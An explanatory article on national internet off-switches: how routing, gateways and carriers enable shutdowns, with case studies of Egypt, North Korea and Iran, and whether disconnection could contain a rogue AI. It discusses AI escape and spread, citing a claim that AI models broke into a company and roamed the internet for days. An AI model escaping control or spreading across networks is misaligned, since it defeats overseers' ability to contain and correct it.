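# Internet off-switches: the case for and against national disconnection capabilities

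## What is an internet off-switch?

An internet off-switch is the technical and legal means by which a government can cut internet connections across a country or region. Using it is called a shutdown. Governments have mostly used it against their own populations, during protests, wars and elections. Egypt's government took nearly all of the country's networks offline in January 2011. Iran's government imposed two nationwide shutdowns in 2026, the second lasting 86 days (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, 2026).

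A different possible use, raised more recently, is against an AI system that has escaped human control and spread across the world's computers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines whether shutting down the internet could help in that situation. Judging the idea requires some knowledge of how internet traffic moves and who can stop it.

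Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising repression meets global resistance*, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries during 2025, compared with 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. They compiled the figures for Access Now, a digital-rights group that campaigns against all shutdowns and defines the term broadly. Björksten (2022), in *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns*, also written for Access Now, treats a block on WhatsApp as a shutdown because people use it to talk to one another, and a block on Wikipedia as censorship because its main purpose is publishing. The 313 shutdowns therefore include cases in which the rest of the internet kept working, so the figure is not a count of national blackouts. The Oxford Internet Institute sorts deliberate disruptions into internet blackouts, network shutdowns, platform blockages and internet slowdowns, and an off-switch mainly concerns the first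 two.

### How a message leaves the country

Suppose someone opens example.org on a phone, and the server that holds the page stands on another continent. The phone connects by radio to a nearby cell tower, and from there the traffic enters the network of the mobile company. That company is the access provider. (At home, the broadband company plays the same part.)

Before the phone can request the page, it needs a numerical address, because the equipment that forwards internet traffic doesn't use names. The phone gets the address from the Domain Name System (DNS) by sending the name to a DNS server, usually one that the access provider runs. If that server has no recent copy of the answer, it works down a hierarchy of other servers, starting with a small set of root servers. A government can interfere with this lookup by ordering providers to return false answers. According to Björksten,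 users can easily get around the simple form of this block by switching to a DNS server that the authorities don't control. Software that has already stored the numerical address can also skip DNS altogether, as Vermeer notes about AI systems.

The internet consists of many networks, called autonomous systems, each controlled by one organisation that sets its routing policy. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) connects them. Each network's routers advertise to their neighbours the blocks of addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass the advertisements on. Every router uses these advertisements to work out where to send a piece of data next. Cloudflare's *What is BGP?* compares the protocol to a postal service that picks a fast route for each letter, but BGP has no central post office, and operators largely have to trust what their neighbours advertise. In 2008 the state-owned Pakistan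 Telecom, trying to block YouTube at home, let a false route spread to other countries and made the site unreachable worldwide for hours. Routers can now check signed records of which network may advertise which addresses, but IEEE's *Border Gateway Protocol* describes checks on the whole path as far less common.

If a network withdraws its route advertisements, other networks lose the path to it. Facebook did this by accident in 2021 and disappeared from the internet for several hours. A government that wants its country offline can order networks to do the same.

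The request moves from the access provider onto the national backbone, the trunk lines that carry large volumes of data around the country. If the server were in the same country, the request might cross to the server's network at an internet exchange point. The Internet Society's *What is an Internet Exchange Point (IXP)?* (2020) explains that these are sites where access providers, mobile operators and large content companies connect to pass traffic to one another. Exchange points save providers money by keeping local traffic off expensive foreign links; the Internet Society puts the saving at 20% or more in some countries. They can also keep local traffic moving when the foreign links fail. This matters for national disconnection, which means cutting a country's links to the global internet, whether or not its domestic networks keep running.

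In this example the server is abroad, so the request goes to an international gateway, where the country's networks connect to networks elsewhere, and from there usually into a submarine cable. Submarine cables carry more than 99% of intercontinental traffic, according to an estimate that Vermeer cites with some caution. Traffic can also leave by satellite, or by overland lines to neighbouring countries. At the far end of the cable, the request crosses one or more foreign networks to reach the server. The reply must then travel back, perhaps by another path, so a block in either direction is enough to stop the exchange from completing.

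Björksten names five places where someone can stop internet traffic: the cell tower, the local provider, the national backbone, the international gateway, and the submarine cable or international backbone. A cut close to the user affects few people, while one at the gateway can affect everyone in the country. Operators can also set a gateway to block only one region's addresses. Governments have very rarely interfered with the core systems that many countries share. He thinks this is probably because so many nations rely on them and international organisations manage them cooperatively.

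To cut traffic at the gateway, operators can withdraw the BGP advertisements that give foreign networks a path in, or leave the advertisements in place and set the routers to discard the data. Iran used the second method in 2026. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that 80–88% of the country's address blocks stayed advertised while routers discarded the traffic, so anyone who monitored only BGP missed the shutdown.

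### Why there is no single button

An internet off-switch consists primarily of telecommunications carriers, which, as Björksten stresses, do the technical work when a government orders a shutdown. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) likewise describes a blackout as an order to internet service providers to disconnect a region or a country. Ordering a handful of companies is much easier than ordering thousands, which is part of the reason Egypt's government could act within hours. Companies also interpret the same order differently, so one carrier's customers may keep more service than another's.

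An off-switch also usually involves a legal power to order the shutdown, which might come from a statute, a licence condition or an emergency decree. Björksten lists the government's legal ability to compel a provider among the things that determine where in the network the cut happens. Authorities who lack this power, or don't trust the companies, can disconnect people without the companies' help. He describes Syrian authorities who often switched off the electricity in areas where people were about to protest. A government may also find a local power utility more dependable than a telephone company with headquarters abroad. Cables can be cut physically too, as attackers did with an axe during Malawi's 2019 election.

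Some governments install filtering devices in advance. These inspect the addresses, domain names and other labels attached to traffic, and block whatever matches a list. Björksten writes that officials often justify the purchase by pointing to child sexual abuse material, but once the devices are in place they can block a messaging service or all traffic. On a national scale they need constant maintenance from the vendor, so this part of the off-switch can depend on the vendor as well as the carriers.

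The Carnegie Endowment expected in 2022 that full blackouts would become less common as governments moved to more precise blocking. It's hard to tell whether that forecast was right, because Access Now's shutdown totals have risen since but include blocks on single platforms as well as blackouts. Iran's 86-day blackout is some evidence against it.

Satellite internet weakens the arrangement, because a subscriber with a dish may not depend on any domestic carrier. But satellite service can be shut down too. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of low-orbit satellite service in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024.

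### Four meanings of "kill switch"

People use "kill switch" to mean at least four different things, and it is easy to apply an argument about one to another by mistake.

The smallest kind of off-switch cuts off one region or one kind of service. Authorities may stop mobile data but leave broadband and landlines working because they think most of the people they want to silence use phones. In 2017, Cameroon's government cut off two regions with about a fifth of the country's population. For a cut like this, the carriers in the area must cooperate, or just whoever runs the cell towers.

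National disconnection cuts a country's internet links to the rest of the world. Local services may keep working if the machines they run on are inside the country and don't depend on anything abroad. Iran and Russia have both prepared to run their domestic networks without foreign connections.

Shutting down the global internet would be far harder than shutting down one country's. Nobody has ever done it, and no government has authority over all the networks involved. Vermeer considers attempts through BGP, DNS and the physical disconnection of exchange points and cables, and finds few, if any, truly central points of failure. A government's ability to shut down the internet in its own country is therefore weak evidence that anyone could shut it down worldwide.

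In the fourth meaning, an off-switch stops an AI model and leaves the internet running. The model's developer or host stops it, so in policy terms this would usually be called a model-level shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the United States, is an example. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists the bill's four measures: stopping inference (the running of a model to produce output), terminating access, suspending an identified pattern of use, and shutting a system down. The German broadcaster DW points out that even if the bill succeeds, it will rely on the cooperation of private companies. Internet off-switches similarly depend on the cooperation of telephone companies.

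Businesses have also adopted the phrase "kill switch". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an AI agent or a company's entire account. The article also describes a 2024 proposal for chips that would not run without valid authorisation. Neither involves cutting anyone's internet connection. In 2010, however, American media used "kill switch bill" to refer to a Senate proposal on emergency powers over the internet, though its sponsors denied that it contained such a switch.

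### The reasons governments give

Rosson and Anthonio counted 125 shutdowns during conflicts in 2025, or 40% of the total, and another 64 during protests. Shutdowns also recur around elections and school exams, which are the easiest to predict. Access Now uses these categories to classify the circumstances of shutdowns, which are separate from the reasons governments give in public. Governments often give no reason. In discussing protests, Rosson and Anthonio report that authorities publicly acknowledged a shutdown in only 33% of cases.

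According to EngageMedia's *What is an internet shutdown?*, national security is the most common justification officials offer, when they give one, and also the vaguest. Officials also say that shutdowns prevent disinformation around elections, cheating during exams and violence during unrest. In wartime they give more specific reasons. Russian authorities disrupted service widely in 2025 over what Access Now (2026) calls "alleged drone threats", wording that suggests the group doubts the explanation. UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, warned in a statement reported by UN Geneva (2026) that governments were increasingly cutting internet access during protests, elections and crises, harming free expression and access to information.

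Cyberattacks are a less common reason, which democracies have given for keeping the power in reserve. In 2011 a representative of Britain's culture ministry gave "a major cyber attack" as an example of a threat serious enough to justify using its powers to suspend internet services.

Containing a rogue AI is newer still. Vermeer defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that their developers or users did not intend; a rogue AI is the system responsible. He is concerned with the extreme case, in which such a system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. Real incidents so far have fallen well short of that, but politicians still point to them. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) cites OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging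 Face and, by its account, roamed the internet unchecked for four days. The kill switch in the article's title is for AI models, which is much narrower than a switch for the internet.

### Containment and eradication

An off-switch could at most contain a rogue AI. If it worked, cutting network connections would stop the AI from spreading to more machines or coordinating the copies it already has. It would not eradicate the AI, because it would not remove it from the machines it already runs on. A copy on a server inside the country would keep running for as long as the server had power, and if nobody had removed it by the time the connection came back, it could start spreading and coordinating with other copies again.

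Using an internet off-switch against a rogue AI is quite different from the older uses. A government that wants to break up a protest may need to stop people organising for only a few days, so a temporary cut can be enough. Against a rogue AI, the same cut would only give the government time to take other measures.

Neither containment nor eradication repairs the effects that an AI agent has already produced outside the environment in which it runs, such as a payment sent or a record altered on someone else's system. *The Law of Stop* calls these effects the "blind spot of stop". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that switching a system off is a practical safeguard when the system runs on known infrastructure. But once the dangerous activity extends beyond the original model or machine, people have to recognise the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and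 interrupt it without creating a worse hazard.

Vermeer finds much the same limit to halting BGP, which he writes "would contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI". People would still have to find and clean the infected machines, and they would have to coordinate that work without the internet.

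## Why can some countries disconnect quickly and others not?

How quickly a government can disconnect its country depends mostly on how many companies run the international gateways and how much power it has over them. A single order is enough if the state controls the only gateway company, but if there are dozens of private ones, officials have to reach them all, and some may stall or refuse. North Korea is the extreme case of centralized state control, though the usual description of its system is out of date.

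### North Korea's links to the outside

North Korea had a single link to the internet, through China, for most of the period from 2010 to 2017. That hasn't been true since, though people often still say it.

North Korea had 1,024 public internet addresses for 24.9 million people in August 2015, according to Aben's *The Internet in North Korea*. A large university elsewhere may have more. All the addresses were registered to one provider, Star Joint Venture, which advertised them through BGP as four routes of 256 addresses each. Egypt had about 3,500 such routes in 2011.

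According to 38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017), the Chinese state carrier China Unicom has connected Star, North Korea's internet provider, to the world since 2010. The satellite operator Intelsat provided a second link for about a year from 2012. Otherwise, China Unicom was the only publicly visible route until 1 October 2017, when a route through TransTeleCom, a subsidiary of Russia's railway operator, appeared in the routing databases. TransTeleCom lays its fibre beside railway tracks, and 38 North presumed that the line crossed the Friendship Bridge, the only crossing between the two countries. The company wouldn't confirm the new link, though it acknowledged a 2009 agreement with North Korea's telecoms corporation. Analysts cited in Business Insider's *A state-sponsored Russian company is providing internet for North Korea* estimated that the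 link was soon handling about 60% of the country's traffic.

The Russian link was still working in March 2025, when Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik who had helped discover it, traced two of the four address blocks. *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA* (Madory, 2025) reports that the rest of the internet reached one block only through China and the other only through Russia. *Nearly all North Korean websites go offline for over 24 hours* (Anews, 2026) still lists TransTeleCom as an alternative provider, and adds that since 2023 the Chinese and Russian services have also routed traffic to a supplementary network based in the Philippines.

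So North Korea has at least two external links, but they protect it less than one might expect because each of the two blocks Madory traced had only one way out. If the Russian link failed, the block behind it would disappear from the internet unless Star started advertising it through China. Something like this seems to have happened at least once. NK News' *North Korea could cut itself off from global internet* describes North Korean websites vanishing when the Russian routes did, while the Chinese routes stayed up. The researcher Junade Ali thought a power shortage was the more likely cause.

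More importantly, all of the traffic still passes through Star, the only domestic provider, so a second foreign supplier can't help much when the fault is there. RNZ's *North Korea's internet hit by a major outage* (2025) quotes Ali on a June 2025 outage that affected every route, both Chinese and Russian. He suspected an internal cause.

### What the outages showed

In December 2014, during the dispute over a Sony Pictures comedy about assassinating Kim Jong Un, North Korea's internet went down completely for some hours. Aben reports a rumour that this was retaliation for the hacking of Sony, and 38 North writes that many people have suspected American intelligence services of at least one attack on the link. Neither establishes who was responsible. The outage is good evidence that the whole country could go offline at once, but it tells us little about how somebody might cause that.

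Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a government has used its off-switch or someone else has broken the connection. Aben looked at several outages in August 2015 and could not rule out a deliberate cut, maintenance or an attack. In one, the connection dropped for 15 minutes, returned for 20, then failed for three hours. He thought this looked more like a malfunction than a decision. During another, on 10 August, between 20% and 35% of test queries to the country's DNS servers still got an answer even though the BGP routes had gone. He suggested that some networks might have kept a path they didn't advertise widely, or that somebody was sending fake answers.

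He also found that both working DNS servers for .kp, North Korea's domain, were in the same address block. If that block lost its route, nobody abroad could look up a .kp name from the original source. Standard engineering advice is to put such servers in different places and on different networks, which a country with one provider can't easily do at home.

The attacks of early 2022 are better documented. NK News' *DDOS attack cuts off North Korea's internet after fifth missile test* reports that a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, took the country offline from about 6 a.m. to noon. It was the second major outage of that year. The country's BGP routes also disappeared, so the attack did more than slow a few websites. A later wave was more powerful but less effective. NK News' *North Korea defends against third wave of cyberattacks*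 describes servers responding very slowly while the routes stayed in place, apparently because the operators had improved the fragile network's defences.

A country can also disrupt its own connection. On 18 March 2025 North Korea obtained its first signed record of who may advertise its addresses. The record permitted only larger blocks of addresses than the ones Star was advertising, so all four of Star's routes became invalid. Within minutes, major international carriers began to reject them. Some carriers didn't check the record, so parts of the internet could still reach the country. The disruption, which Madory puts at more than 16 hours, ended when North Korea published additional records.

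North Korea's most recent large outage began on 20 October 2026 and lasted 32 hours on and off. More than 40 official sites became unstable or unreachable, and the state news agency was offline for 19 of the first 24 hours. *North Korean websites hit by intermittent outages, analysts say* (2026) cites a monitoring service that detected nearly six hours of disruption to the BGP routes. In The Straits Times' *North Korean internet was hit by DDoS cyberattack, network monitoring firm says*, Madory attributes the outage to a DDoS attack because traffic from Vietnam and Venezuela surged as the sites began to fail. He had data on only part of the traffic, and South Korean experts also mentioned the unreliable power supply. The Chinese and Russian links and the Philippine network that the country had by then did not keep the sites up.

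### Who in North Korea would notice

Almost nobody in North Korea uses the global internet. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) estimates that fewer than 100,000 people can open foreign websites. Defector testimony collected by the South Korean human-rights group PSCORE suggests a much smaller number. According to Digital Watch's summary, *New research reveals realities of going online in North Korea*, a handful of families close to Kim and some foreigners have full access, and a few thousand officials, researchers and other privileged people have limited access. 38 North's list is somewhat wider and includes major universities, large companies and the military's hacking units. These figures are all partly guesses, since nobody can run a survey inside the country.

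Everyone else has at most the domestic network, Kwangmyong. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, explains that it uses only private addresses, which routers on the global internet don't forward traffic to, so its users and people on the internet can't reach each other. The network had 22 shopping sites by 2021, and 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026) describes mobile payment and shopping apps that have spread from the capital to other cities.

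North Korea is a poor guide to what national disconnection would be like elsewhere. Its government could cut the foreign links and most of the population would see no change, because it never let them use those links. Iran and Russia have had to prepare their domestic networks for people who already depended on foreign services.

### Egypt, January 2011

Egypt is more informative, because it had several providers and a population that used the internet.

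The cut came late on Thursday 27 January, two days after large protests began. Network monitors normally recorded between 200 and 400 BGP announcements a minute for Egyptian addresses. A graph published by CircleID (2011) shows the number rising sharply shortly after 22:00 UTC, just past midnight in Cairo. The surge occurred because when a network withdraws a route, its neighbours look for another path and announce it to their own neighbours, and this continues until every router has found that no path is left.

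A government doesn't have to contact every company that sells internet access to disconnect a country, only those that carry its international connections. In Egypt, the routes had gone by 22:34 UTC. *Egypt Leaves the Internet (Renesys blog)* (2011) quotes a count by Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, of about 3,500 routes withdrawn almost simultaneously. The original Renesys post, *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011), reports that the government appeared to have ordered providers to close their international connections. *Egypt leaves the internet (and returns)* (NForce, 2011), which reproduces the Renesys text, names the four most important providers as Link Egypt, Vodafone/Raya, Telecom Egypt and Etisalat Misr. Banks, schools, embassies and smaller businesses that bought their connections from these four went offline with them.

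The cables kept working. Egypt lies on the main fibre routes between Europe and Asia, and Cowie noted that evening that traffic crossing the country appeared unaffected. The providers had stopped advertising Egyptian addresses, which they could do and undo from a keyboard.

One provider, Noor, stayed up for nearly four days. The authorities may have left it alone at first because it carried the Egyptian stock exchange's website, though this is a guess. At 22:14 UTC on Monday 31 January, Eubanks (2011) reported in *Connectivity status for Egypt*, a thread on a network operators' mailing list, that Noor's routes had disappeared and that the stock exchange seemed to have gone offline too.

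By the next day, someone on the list had reported that the prime minister had promised to restore service soon. Cowie (2011) confirmed in the same thread, *Connectivity status for Egypt*, that routes had started to return at 09:29 UTC on Wednesday 2 February. Less than two hours later, another list member counted about 2,500 routes. The main cut had lasted about five days and eleven hours.

Egypt's shutdown was fast but incomplete. Four companies were enough to remove nearly all of the country from the internet in about half an hour, but a provider with foreign connections kept working for most of the shutdown. A government that wants to disrupt a protest can probably tolerate that gap. The gap matters much more if the aim is to stop a piece of software from leaving the country.

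In a more recent case, the Taliban authorities cut fibre service in several Afghan provinces during September 2025, and on the 29th they took the whole country offline, including mobile service. Connections returned on 1 October. Afghanistan is landlocked and has overland fibre links to several neighbours. Having several routes didn't keep its users online, because the authorities could order the companies on the Afghan side to cut service.

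### Counting the companies

In 2012, after Syria dropped off the internet, Renesys tried to work out which other countries could also be cut off. Nextgov's *What's your country's risk of Internet blackout?* (2012) describes how Renesys used the global routing table to count the domestic providers in each country with direct, visible connections to foreign providers. Renesys reasoned that a government would have to coerce these companies to disconnect the country.

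Renesys put countries with only one or two such providers in its highest risk band, which it called severe. Its slides list Cuba, Greenland, Libya, Syria, Myanmar and North Korea as examples (Renesys, 2013). The count doesn't measure repression, since a small, remote population like Greenland's may only be able to support one provider, whatever its politics. At the other end were about 32 countries with more than 40 providers, including Canada, the United States and the Netherlands. Renesys thought a rapid nationwide shutdown wasn't plausible in these countries, according to Gizmodo, which republished the ranking. Other countries fell in between, with the risk declining as the number of providers rose.

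The method counts domestic companies and ignores how many foreign suppliers each has, which seems right given North Korea's experience. TransTeleCom became Star's second supplier in 2017, but the government still needed to contact only one company to disconnect the country.

The number of companies with a foreign connection matters so much because a complete cut requires all of them to obey. Suppose a government sends them all the same order, and each obeys within the hour with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a complete cut within the hour is then *pⁿ* for *n* companies. The table compares a country with two gateway operators, one with five (the four large Egyptian providers plus Noor) and one with 41, just above Renesys's top threshold.

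| Chance that each company obeys | 2 companies | 5 companies | 41 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 12% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 1% |

A government that has to order only two companies to disconnect can expect a complete cut even if they are only fairly obedient. If it has to order 41 companies that each obey 95% of the time, it should expect about two not to comply. For a 90% chance of a complete cut, each of the 41 would have to obey about 99.7% of the time.

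The independence assumption is the weakest part of this. Companies in the same country face the same police and courts, so they may all give in together, and then 41 isn't much harder than five. Or one company's public refusal might encourage others to refuse. The formula also leaves out practical differences. Officials can visit two offices in one night and watch the engineers do the work. For 41, they need an up-to-date list, contacts who answer the phone after midnight, and a way to check who has complied.

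A government may also not need a complete cut. Renesys accepted that shutting down the largest providers could badly impair service even in a well-connected country, but it thought closing all the remaining paths was implausible. The count is therefore a better guide to how hard a complete cut would be than to how much damage the first few shutdown orders would do.

A count taken from the routing table is also incomplete because, as Aben points out, BGP doesn't show whether a connection between two networks consists of one physical cable or several, or how much traffic it can carry. If a dozen independent companies all rent space in the same cable, whoever controls that cable can cut them all off. The ranking also dates from 2012, so it isn't a reliable guide to any particular country today.

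CAIDA, an American research centre that studies internet infrastructure, raises a different objection in a research proposal: the ranking covers only governments forcing local operators to shut their own international links. An attacker with other aims or access to other targets might find different weak points. A later study, *The Resilience of the Internet to Colluding Country Induced Connectivity Disruptions* (2015), addresses part of that problem. It maps the internet's routing country by country and examines how far a group of countries acting together could separate two others, isolate several, or split the internet into pieces that can't communicate. It finds that connections between countries have strengthened over time, which should make such isolation harder on average, though not necessarily for a country whose own connections all run through one company.

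### Cutting a country off from outside

A design that lets a government disconnect its country with one order also gives outsiders very few things to attack.

The most obvious way for outsiders to disconnect a country is through its foreign supplier. While China Unicom was North Korea's only route to the internet, someone in Beijing could have ended the country's access without consulting anyone in Pyongyang. In 2017 the United States was pressing China to stop all business with North Korea, which would have included this link. The Register's *Russian telco backs up North Korea's sole Internet link* (2017) reports speculation that North Korea turned to Russia because it had become wary of China's leverage. A country that buys from dozens of foreign carriers in different jurisdictions is much less exposed, since all of them would have to agree to drop it.

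Outsiders can also overload the connection without any carrier's cooperation, as happened in 2022 and probably in 2026. When every user in the country shares one small provider, a flood of traffic aimed at a single target can affect all of them. 38 North cites a Washington Post report that US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, ran denial-of-service attacks against North Korean military hackers in 2017. The Russian route appeared just after that operation was due to end. The hacking collective Anonymous has claimed most of the other attacks on the link, so such attacks evidently don't require a state's resources.

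A third way to attack a country's connection is to falsify its signed routing records. North Korea's error in March 2025 was apparently accidental, but in 2024 someone deliberately did much the same thing to Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator. The attacker got into Orange España's account at the European address registry and published false records, and carriers around the world began to reject the company's legitimate routes. The outage was limited to Orange España, but all of North Korea's public addresses belong to Star, so the same attack there would affect the whole country.

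However, outsiders may have reasons not to cut North Korea's internet link. The Register points out that a complete cutoff would deny the United States a route for attacking the country. Researchers abroad would lose access to the state media sites they rely on for information about it.

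## How have Iran and Russia prepared to run without the global internet?

Banks, shops and public offices may depend on computers abroad, and those that do start to fail when a government cuts the country's foreign links. Egypt's government restored service after five and a half days. Iran's government kept its country offline for almost three months in 2026, partly because it had spent well over a decade on a domestic network that runs without foreign connections.

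Russia's government has put filtering equipment inside the networks of the country's many network operators and has rehearsed disconnection, but there is no public evidence that it has ever kept the whole country offline for more than a few hours.

### Iran's domestic network and gateways

Iran's domestic network, the National Information Network, connects people in Iran to servers in Iran without sending their traffic abroad. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) notes that officials present the network as a matter of cybersecurity and digital sovereignty, but that it has also become a central tool for suppressing unrest.

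Iran's domestic network has taken a long time to build. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, head of the National Centre for Cyberspace, says in Mehr News Agency's *هشدار به استارتاپهای همکار اسرائیل؛ضربات سنگین به دشمن در حوزه سایبری* that the late supreme leader ordered work on it years before the state founded its Supreme Council of Cyberspace in 2011–12. State media announced the network's launch in August 2016. In November 2026 Aghamiri conceded that it was still below its target level and lagged in some areas, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026).

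He also said that domestic banking, ride-hailing and messaging keep working fully when the foreign links are down. He is responsible for the network, so his admission is probably more credible than his praise, but journalists' accounts are fairly similar. The National's *Internet restored to tens of millions in Iran after three-month blackout* (2026) reports that banking and delivery services continued during the 2026 blackout. However, users complained of poor service and heavy censorship on the domestic network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026).

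Iran's off-switch also depends on its two main international gateways. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries most of the traffic, while a research institute known as IPM mainly serves universities. Aceto and colleagues cite reports that the government controls all the major telecom operators in one way or another. These operators get their foreign connections through TIC, so TIC can disconnect their customers without the operators' help. Egypt's government, by contrast, had to get four companies to obey at the same time.

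### The shutdowns from 2019 to 2026

Aceto and colleagues count three major nationwide disruptions between 2019 and 2025, and two more followed in 2026. Not all were complete blackouts.

| Shutdown | Length | Circumstances | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Protests over fuel prices | Withdrawn routes and discarded traffic |
| September 2022 | Nightly for about 2 weeks, roughly 100 hours in all | Protests after the death of Mahsa Amini | Mobile networks switched off at night |
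| June 2025 | 1 to 2 weeks, depending on the source | War with Israel | Filtering at the gateway |
| January 2026 | 10 to 20 days, depending on the source | Nationwide protests | Discarded traffic, with domestic services also cut at first |
| February to May 2026 | 86 to 88 days | War with the United States and Israel | Discarded traffic, with the domestic network running |

During Iran's 2019 shutdown, providers disconnected their customers in different ways, and some access to the domestic network survived. Aceto and colleagues attribute the shutdown primarily to the withdrawal of BGP routes, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found a wider mix of methods. The share of Iran's address blocks with an advertised route was still about 85% on 17 November, then fell to 62.3% by the 20th and 54.7% by the 21st. Because users experienced a near-total blackout even though more than half of the blocks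 still had a route at the lowest point, TIC must also have been discarding traffic.

Iran's 2022 shutdown left fixed lines working, which limited the economic and political damage. In June 2025 the government restricted internet access, saying it was deterring Israeli cyberattacks. It left the routes in place and filtered traffic at the gateway, which cut international traffic by about 90% while selected domestic services kept working.

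Iran's January 2026 shutdown began with regional cuts on 29 December, some so local that they affected one protest area and left nearby places partly connected. The nationwide cut came on 8 January, when traffic started falling sharply at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. The cut took longer than Egypt's, even though Iran's traffic was more centralised.

At first the authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give officials privileged access. Protesters can use a domestic network to talk to one another, so it doesn't help a government that wants to stop them from doing so. According to Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout*, the January cut was meant to prevent opponents from coordinating demonstrations.

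Sources disagree about when the shutdown ended. Aceto and colleagues date the total shutdown to 8–18 January, but the traffic that returned on the 18th soon dropped to almost nothing again. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka put the restoration on the 25th. Aghamiri claims in Mehr News Agency's *ایران کے پاس اسٹار لنک کنٹرول کرنے کی ٹیکنالوجی موجود ہے* that the internet was completely off only once that winter, for a few hours, and that everything else was a restriction. A little traffic continued throughout, so his claim may be true in a very strict sense, but by that standard even the 88-day blackout would not count as a shutdown.

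In late January, the Iranian authorities restored access only to an allowlist of services, including Google, Gmail, GitHub and ChatGPT. They now blocked WhatsApp, which had generally worked before. Traffic was at about 25% of its earlier level. A pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce offered international access to applicants who proved their identity in person, registered a fixed address and signed a pledge not to misuse the connection.

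On 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked, the government cut the country off again, citing espionage, surveillance and cyberattacks. The blackout continued for seven weeks after the 8 April ceasefire, more than half its total length. That makes wartime necessity a less convincing explanation for the whole period, though the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, argued that security threats persisted.

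### Was the 2026 blackout the longest on record?

The claim that this shutdown set a record comes from the monitoring group NetBlocks, which The National quotes as calling it the longest nationwide shutdown "in modern history". Ynetnews reports the record with an exception for North Korea and gives the shutdown's length as 2,093 hours. The Los Angeles Times says only that it was one of the longest, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka say only that it was the longest documented in Iran.

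Sources give different lengths for the shutdown because they count the days differently. Aceto and colleagues report that it began at about 07:00 UTC on 28 February, and Ynetnews reports the first signs of connectivity returning at about 12:00 UTC on 26 May, which is 87 days and five hours later, or 2,093 hours. The 88-day figure counts both the first and last dates. The 86-day figure starts on 1 March, when Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's scan data showed the full collapse, though they also saw signs of partial enforcement the day before.

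Libya is the best candidate for a nationwide shutdown longer than the 2026 blackout. Muammar Gaddafi's government stopped almost all of the country's internet traffic in early March 2011, during the civil war, and most users in Tripoli didn't get it back until late August, more than five months later. Whether this counts is debatable, because some government users stayed online and rebel-held areas found other connections. NetBlocks began its work several years later, so it has no measurements of its own from that time. The 2026 blackout is probably the longest that NetBlocks has measured, and it affected far more internet users than Libya's, but calling it the "longest in history" is too strong.

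Regional shutdowns have lasted longer. After deadly riots in Ürümqi in July 2009, China's government cut off Xinjiang, a region of about 22 million people, for 312 days, until May 2010. Residents lost access to the rest of China's internet as well as the world's. They could still use a limited set of local websites, including those of banks and government offices, and the authorities gradually added a few national ones. The shutdown showed that a government could keep a large population on a small local network for most of a year, though Xinjiang had the support of the rest of China's economy and administration.

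### How researchers located the block

Iran's government discloses little about how it manages its network, so researchers infer it from measurements. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka compared three views of the country's network between January and June 2026.

The first was BGP. They used archived snapshots of the global routing table to calculate what share of Iran's address blocks had an advertised route.

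For active probing, the researchers tried to connect to one fixed address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks from servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. They did this 169 times between 7 and 25 April, then about twice a day until late June.

The daily scans came from Censys, a company that regularly scans the whole internet. They show how many addresses in Iran appear to have a working machine behind them.

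If TIC had withdrawn its routes, the BGP figure would have collapsed along with the probe and scan figures. If it kept advertising routes but discarded the traffic, only the probes and scans would show the shutdown.

| Period | BGP: blocks with a route | Probes: blocks that answered | Scans: visible addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January, before the first shutdown | 87.6% | Not yet running | About 935,000 |
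| April, during the second shutdown | 85–87% | About 2% | About 11,000 at the start of the month |
| After service returned | 86.1% (late May) | About 10.5% | 3.34 million (June) |

The BGP figure barely moved, so something was discarding the traffic, probably at TIC's gateway. The evidence for that location is that networks under separate management collapsed together. In January the number of visible addresses fell by 98.7% at the state telecom company, 95.5% at commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile networks. If each company had acted separately, some would probably have held out, as Noor did in Egypt.

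The probe results support this. In April, probes from each of the five cities got no reply from between 96.5% and 97.4% of the blocks, so a fault on one foreign route was unlikely to be the cause. On 26 May, probes from all five cities showed the same 430 or so blocks changing state within about 18 hours, while the BGP figure moved by only 0.2 percentage points over the same dates. A single change at the gateway explains this much better than hundreds of separate decisions.

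A single address that doesn't respond is weak evidence of disconnection, since there may be no machine there or a firewall may be blocking the probe. The sudden change in the response rate is stronger evidence than the rate itself. For the same reason, the 10.5% doesn't mean that only a tenth of Iran came back online. The probing began in April, so there is no figure from before the shutdown to compare it with.

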